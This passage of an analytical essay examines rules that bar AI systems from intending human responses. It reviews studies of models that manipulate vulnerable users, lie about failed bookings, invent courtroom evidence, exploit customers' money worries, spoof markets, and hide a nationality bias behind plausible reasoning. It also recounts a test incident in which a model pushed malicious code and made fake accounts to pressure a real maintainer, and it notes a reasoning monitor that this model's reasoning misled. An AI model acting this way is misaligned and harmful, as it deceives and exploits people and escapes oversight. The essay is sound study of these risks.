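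In the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used, context swapping failed, and users' tastes drift under any recommender. The drift under ordinary training is a coincident byproduct, and comparing it with the drift under population-based training shows what selection adds. In 20 matched pairs of runs, Krueger and colleagues found that selection made recommenders accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically until only one type remained.

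Better recommendations might explain some of the extra drift. But at equal accuracy, selection still increased drift among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that some of the drift was sought. Below that level, selection reduced drift, so a designer who tested only weak recommenders would have thought selection harmless. The comparison suits this question, but it covers only simulated users.

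### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, using a simulated user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down as the reward. In the four settings, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, asked whether to try something harmful, booked a trip, or discussed politics. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training.

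The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The background notes for these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. The trained model encouraged the 2% in their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes did not call the exploitable users gullible. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

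An average rate can therefore be misleading. For 98 users in 100, pleasing the user and helping them led to the same advice. In training, the model learned to identify the other two and treat them differently. Those two are the users who most need the rule, but a rule-writer who learned that approval coincides with harm for only 2 users in 100 might reasonably think the problem is small.

Approval is the goal in all of these settings, but the harm that follows is a means to it in some and a byproduct in others. Users who asked whether to try something harmful reported back after doing it, and a good experience raised their later ratings, so their harmful act was a means to approval. The therapy conversations ended after one reply, so nothing a user did afterwards could affect the score. If an encouraged user went on to take drugs, the drug use would be a byproduct. A rule against relying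 on users' drug use would therefore rule out the first model's behavior but not the second's, although both models encourage drug use. The designer could instead bar the model from relying on approval, but this training rewards only approval, so the model would have nothing left to learn from.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, the system's booking tool always failed, and the unfiltered model learned to tell users that their trip was booked. With the filter, the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling. This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy in a trained system, because the filter removed some replies but user satisfaction still determined which of the remaining ones were rewarded. It is not quite side-effect laundering, because the filter targeted harm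 rather than reliance on human responses.

All of this happened with simulated users. The researchers concede that the setting in which users report back is unrealistic, and argue only that a small minority of real people might give such feedback.

One episode involving real users began in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

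The training again rewarded approval, among other things. The users' anger and impulsive acts are harder to classify. Angry users may have given more thumbs-up, so that their anger helped select the behaviour, or the anger may have come with an agreeable style that users liked for other reasons. OpenAI gives no figures that would settle this and calls its diagnosis an early assessment.

Removing the ratings from training might not have been enough. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. By launching it for that reason, OpenAI selected for approval a second time, much as the insurer's sales department selected for fear.

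### Winning customers, voters and jurors

Commercial goals might better support the second view, since a product can sell on its merits. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winners. The table shows results for a variant called text feedback, in which the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. A gain of 5 means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the original.

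| Task and harm | Model | Gain (points) | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
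| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content usually became more common, but most messages still contained none. Qwen made about four more misleading pitches per thousand. Llama's posts won more likes while containing less disinformation, so more likes do not always come with more disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading pitches and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The measure of disinformation is also narrow, because it counts any figure missing from the source, whether or not the figure is true.

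Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the facts provided. The experiment had no comparison group without that instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction helped. The instruction evidently wasn't enough to stop the increases, and nothing in the reward encouraged the model to follow it.

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not. Customers' false belief was a means to sales if that claim won them over, but a byproduct if they preferred the pitch for its livelier style. El and Zou find that gains and harms mostly rose together, which fits either explanation. They also showed people pitches from before and after Llama's training, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 56% of 925 choices. This is good evidence that the persuasion works on people, but not that the false claims persuaded them.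 A researcher could test that by removing the claim and asking people to choose again.

Researchers can more easily study whether falsehoods are rewarded when the writer has a fixed set of facts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), one language model acts as prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another acts as a juror. The prosecutor has a list of evidence and three turns to speak. Its reward is essentially the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a sceptical juror, 100 steps of training raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six.

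The researchers then analysed 8,800 exchanges, controlling for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. The tactics most strongly associated with conviction included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change their mind, as well as some honest ones, such as logical argument. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the invented evidence helped secure convictions and didn't merely accompany good advocacy.

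Not all of the invented claims were deceitful. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that such claims were invented. But an honest mistake can still be a sought byproduct, because training keeps persuasive mistakes and discards the rest.

Wei and colleagues next subtracted points for each forbidden tactic. This penalizes conduct, whereas the penalty used by Carroll and colleagues applies to changes in users' preferences. Over 200 training steps, the two models' use of these tactics fell by about 56%, while their effect on the juror's belief still grew by about 27%. Without the penalty, the effect grew much more. Starting from a few hundred examples of honest persuasion by a stronger model improved the trade-off. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded with training. So persuasion and manipulation can be partly separated, with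 some loss of persuasion. Changing the juror's belief was the goal throughout, so we can't infer from this result what would happen if it earned no points.

### Models already in use

The models in these training experiments are small. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing models, some of them recent, without further training. Each model first advised customers on everyday choices between two options, then received a hidden instruction to get the customer to take the option it hadn't recommended. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to accept a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model had recommended the refund in all 20 trials, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

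Customers' messages came in matched pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". The researchers measured how much the hidden goal increased the models' use of the customer's situation as leverage in each version. Across the nine open models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when customers mentioned money worries than when they said they had none, and 6.7 points larger for distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

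Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to do so. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most about 2% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31%, but used customers' money worries less often than their comfortable finances. A model can therefore pursue a sales goal without singling out vulnerable people, at least in short exchanges.

The experiment doesn't give a general rate, because Jiang and colleagues always chose a goal that the model would have advised against. A shop assistant whose employer wants to sell what the customer needs has less reason to manipulate them. The study also measured replies, not what customers did. It describes an experiment by Sabour and others in which advisers with a hidden aim made people's odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times higher, yet people still rated them as helpful.

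If a customer takes the voucher because the model appealed to their finances, their decision is the goal and the pressure they feel is a means. Their money worries are neither a goal nor a means, because the customer had them before the conversation began. A path-specific objective would not protect the customer from this use of their worries, since they would have been just as worried under any default action.

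### Orders that mislead other traders

American law defines "spoofing" in financial markets by the trader's intention. Traders spoof a market when they place orders that they do not mean to fill. For example, a trader who owns shares places large bids just below the current price. Other traders see the apparent demand and bid higher, and the trader sells to them and cancels the original bids. The law describes spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", and the regulator's guidance excludes conduct that is merely reckless.

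Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put a Q-learning agent into a simulated market and rewarded it only for profit. He had already trained a detector, which gives a score from 0 to 1, on the orders of a hand-written spoofing program. He compared the agent with one that could not cancel orders and two that he steered away from spoofing. One of these two received a smaller reward for profits made while the detector was active, and the other became less likely to choose actions that would activate it.

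| Agent | Detector score | Agent's average profit | Average loss of traders who watch the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Rewarded for profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Guided through its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Guided through its choice of actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

For the agent rewarded only for profit, the other traders' response looks like a means to that profit. Its bids made them pay more, and it sold at the higher price. But the agent had no representation of the other traders, only a few facts such as whether it held shares and whether its orders were still open. A court might well find no intent to cancel, and Byrd suggests that such accidental spoofing may not break current law. The other traders were simple programs, so the result is weak evidence of how easily people would be misled.

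Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. His figures leave room for doubt, because the traders who watch the order book still lost almost 50 times as much to them as to the agent that could not cancel. The guided agents may have found a profitable and honest use for low bids, or they may have found orders that misled others without resembling the hand-written program. In the second case, the misled traders would be a sought byproduct of passing the test. The same detector guided and graded the agents, so its results can't show which explanation is right. The second is a real possibility, since *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to spoof a simulated market and disguise this as market making, the legitimate business of standing ready to buy and sell.

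### What a direct experiment would need

None of these researchers trained a system under an intention-only restriction and then measured the response that the restriction was meant to protect. To do so, they would need to train copies of one model on the same task under different rules:

- no restriction
- a filter that rejects messages relying on the protected response, like rules 1 and 2
- a score that leaves out the benefits of the response, like rule 3
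- a limit on the response itself, like rule 4

They would also need a default message to establish the usual level. R₀ is the response above that level with no restriction, and R₃ is the response above it under the third rule. The ratio R₃/R₀ is the share of the response that remains when the system gains nothing from it. For the insurer's fear sales, it is 8/16, or one half. Values near 0 would support the second view, and values near 1 would support the fourth. The same ratio for the filter, rule 1, would measure laundering. It is 14/16, so seven-eighths of the fear sales pass through the filter.

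A single task would give only one such ratio. The researchers would have to draw many tasks from real uses, before knowing which ones cause trouble, to learn how often goals and responses coincide. Jiang and colleagues' 540 customer scenarios could be a starting point if some of the hidden goals matched what the model would have recommended anyway.

The third rule is hard to apply to real people, because the researchers would have to estimate how customers who were frightened would have behaved if calm. If fear stayed high, they would not know whether the cause was coincidence or a bad estimate. They could avoid the problem by choosing a task in which the response can't affect the score. For instance, a panel of flood experts could score bulletins for clarity and accuracy, and the researchers could then measure fear among residents who had no part in the scoring. Any fear above the usual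 level would be a coincident byproduct.

Studies of how often useful goals and manipulated responses coincide would have to measure people's responses, not infer them from the AI's wording. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) shows one way to do this. It reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India that recorded both what the model did and how participants' beliefs and decisions changed. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study had 10,101 participants, and how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

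An ordinary sample might include too few of the people most at risk. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a trial with 1,000 participants will include about 20 of them, or four in each of five groups. The researchers would need to recruit such people deliberately or run a much larger trial. They should also repeat the trial with weaker and stronger systems, since selection increased drift only among the more accurate recommenders. They should run it both with and without a later step that keeps the copies with the highest total sales. They would need to grade the system with a different test from the one they use to restrict it.

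Frightening vulnerable people on purpose would be hard to justify, and Williams and colleagues give ethical concerns as one reason for not using real users. A trial could provoke a milder response, such as urgency about a small purchase, and explain the purpose to participants afterwards. Its results might not carry over to fear of a flood.

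## Whether an AI's intentions can be established from outside

The insurer can tell that its system earns nothing for fear under rule 3, because the insurer wrote the score. A trained language model is harder to judge, because its developer knows what training rewarded but the model may have learned to aim at something else. A restriction on intention helps only if someone can find out what the model is aiming at. An inspector can change a system's situation and watch what it does, read the reasons it gives, or examine the activity inside its network.

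### Changing the situation

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system still acts to bring it about. They tried it on GPT-4. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a related method it had used to investigate a real incident.

In July, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on an exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure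 the maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The plan needed the maintainer's approval, which was a human response. But in its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If that was why it went ahead, learning that the maintainer was a real person should have stopped it.

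Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run. On long tasks the model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Another program supplied the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

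With about four clarifications of who would be harmed, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it attacked as often as before, including in every run with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

This rules out the explanation that the model attacked because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to hurt the maintainer. A system that cared only about the flag would also behave the same way whether or not it hurt a stranger, and any harm would be a side effect.

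The replays did not directly test whether the model intended to win the maintainer's approval. The researchers could have guaranteed that approval by having the project accept the code at once, then checked whether the pressure stopped. They could also have given the model the flag and checked whether it dropped the plan. One clarification came close to such a test by stating that the attack would not lead to the flag. A system that attacked only to get the flag, and accepted this statement, should have given up. Mythos 5 may have continued because it doubted the statement or because it was following its own notes, which still listed the malicious code among the next steps. The replays don't provide enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

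The model might also have concluded, despite the clarifications, that the maintainer was simulated. Under a definition of intention based on the agent's own beliefs, it would then not have intended to pressure a real person, just as Louis did not intend to run over his uncle. Järviniemi and colleagues found reason to distrust such a conclusion when they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications. The longer an attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. But in 18 of the 25 runs, another model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen during the run was evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise.

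The same method can give a different result for another system, which counts in the method's favour. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of separate incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of an exercise. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often, so its behaviour did depend on whether it had permission.

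These tests are informative only if a system behaves in them as it would in real use. In a broader set of 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to reason that someone was testing whether they would respect limits, and the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is due to that reasoning.

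Changing the situation can also fail to reveal reasons that lie in a system's training. Suppose the insurer's training process favoured an alarming tone because it frightened customers into buying cover, and the trained system now writes that way to everyone. If an inspector tells it that frightened customers no longer buy, it may write as before, like the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. The inspector would conclude that the system doesn't intend the fear, even though those sales explain its tone. Usually only the developer can discover this, by removing those sales from training and checking whether the alarming tone still develops.

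### Reading the system's reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inspector can easily read it. The preliminary study *Do models say what they learn?* tested how far to trust such reasoning in a case where the researchers already knew the true basis of each decision.

Researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to recommend whether to lend applicants $5,000. They instructed it to assess whether each applicant would repay, but rewarded it during training for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. It learned to do this within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, yet it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only in a recap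 of the application.

Instead, the model changed how it judged everything else. One 65-year-old Canadian man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, which the model called a minor concern. When the researchers changed only his nationality, the model treated the same shortfall as a sign of financial strain and rejected him.

One might suspect that the written reasoning has no influence and that the model decides from nationality alone. To check, the researchers took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed and swapped the nationality in the application. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The reasoning therefore did determine most recommendations, but nationality had already shaped the reasoning:

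nationality → reasoning → recommendation

An inspector might confirm that the insurer's system acts on its written reasons and still not know what shaped those reasons. Comparing the two versions of the loan application exposes the bias at once, but it does so by changing the situation rather than by trusting the written reasons.

The study covers one small model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. The model also learned nearly all the other biases the researchers tried, including ones based on age or occupation, and rarely cited most of them. All these rules were simple enough to follow without explicit reasoning, but the researchers expect more complicated strategies to need it, which would give an inspector more to read. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found more generally that when instructions conflict with behaviour that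 training rewarded, models write plausible reasoning to justify that behaviour.

A model's invalid arguments can be evidence about its intentions if they all favor the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

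Mythos 5 may have made these mistakes innocently, since it knew it was in an exercise and might have expected everything it found to be part of it. But a lack of ability doesn't explain the mistakes, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them. The researchers think Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards completing its task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets in separate incidents because it believed the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It also found that a program for monitoring models' reasoning would have missed an incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify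 the environment as simulated.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for a system's reasons in its activations, the numbers its network computes. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from those numbers. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compared probes with a monitor, the small language model GPT-5-nano, which read the full written reasoning.

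In one study, researchers gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint made a model switch to B, they called its reasoning motivated. If the model chose B either way, they called it aligned. This distinction resembles the one between sought and coincident byproducts, because the answer is the same in both cases and the difference is whether the hint helped select it. For two of the three types of hint, the researchers excluded responses that openly mentioned the hint.

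A probe's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would score 50%. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes scored 65–82% across models, question sets and hints. These early probes separated motivated answers from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though the margin was smaller for the Llama model than for the other two.

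The early probes' scores are too low to settle individual cases. Suppose a probe of similar quality caught 80% of the insurer's messages that relied on fear and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest. If 5 messages in every 100 relied on fear, the probe would flag 4 of them, along with 19 that did not. An inspector could use it to decide which messages to examine, but not as grounds for penalising the insurer.

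Probes also depend on evidence from changed situations. Mirtaheri and Belkin had to ask each question without the hint as well to know which answers were motivated. To train a probe for reliance on fear, the insurer would first need many messages already sorted by whether they were selected partly because they cause fear.

Even then, the probe might detect something that merely accompanies a motive. A model that is unsure of an answer is probably more likely to take a hint, so an early probe might partly detect uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether the results extend beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints. A stronger monitor might also have narrowed the gap.

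Anthropic used all three kinds of evidence to investigate the incident with the software library. Mythos 5's activations gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. The edited replays were more informative. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model's actions changed little until the evidence became unambiguous, at which point the model stopped.

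### Presuming intention

If inspectors can rarely prove what a system aims at, a rule could presume that the system aimed at a human response unless the operator shows otherwise. This presumption could be narrower than Ayres and Balkin's, which covers every reasonable and foreseeable consequence. It would apply only if the operator or its system foresaw the response and the response raised the system's score. The operator could rebut it by showing that the benefit made no difference to what the system did. The presumption wouldn't apply to the river bulletins, because alarm can't raise a score that depends on gauges.

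The presumption replaces a hard question about aims with two easier ones. The insurer's estimates show that it expects fear sales, and its scoring formula shows whether they count towards the score. The presumption also puts the burden of proof on whoever has the best access to the system. Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence about the causes of Mythos 5's behaviour relatively indirect because they lacked information about its training, but the insurer can rerun the selection with fear sales set to zero.

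| Case | Does fear raise the system's score? | Did fear sales help select the outcome? | Result of the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming bulletin under rule 1 | Yes | Yes | Correctly applies |
| Discounted bulletin under rule 2, no tolerance | Yes | No | Wrongly applies unless the insurer rebuts it |
| Discounted bulletin under rule 3 | No | No | Correctly does not apply |
| Alarming copies kept by the sales department | No | Yes | Wrongly does not apply |

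In the table, whether the presumption is right depends on whether fear sales helped select the outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the fear under rule 2 is intended, so a rule-writer who adopted that definition would not see that result as a mistake.

Rerunning the selection is easy with four plans, but the developer of a language model might have to retrain it at great expense and still get an unclear result. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, even with access to its own training data. Some operators whose systems did not seek a response would therefore be unable to prove it, and they might stop sending useful messages that happen to worry people.

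A presumption of intention could also apply to systems that rely on a response for good reasons. Suppose the river service scored its bulletins partly on how many residents moved their cars to higher ground. Frightened residents would move more cars, so alarm would raise the score, and the service probably couldn't rebut the presumption. It would have to argue separately that the danger justified the alarm.

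The rule would also not cover responses that nobody foresaw. Byrd's trading agent, for example, had no representation of the traders it misled. The rule-writer could extend the rule to responses that a careful operator would have foreseen, but it would then also apply to more operators whose systems had not sought the response.

The sales department escapes the presumption because fear adds nothing to any copy's own score. The presumption could close this gap by covering any gain to the insurer. It would then also apply under rule 3, since the company keeps the money from fear sales. The insurer could rebut it under rule 3 with a single rerun, but not for the copies its sales department had selected. Companies would therefore have a good reason to remove fear sales from every stage of selection.
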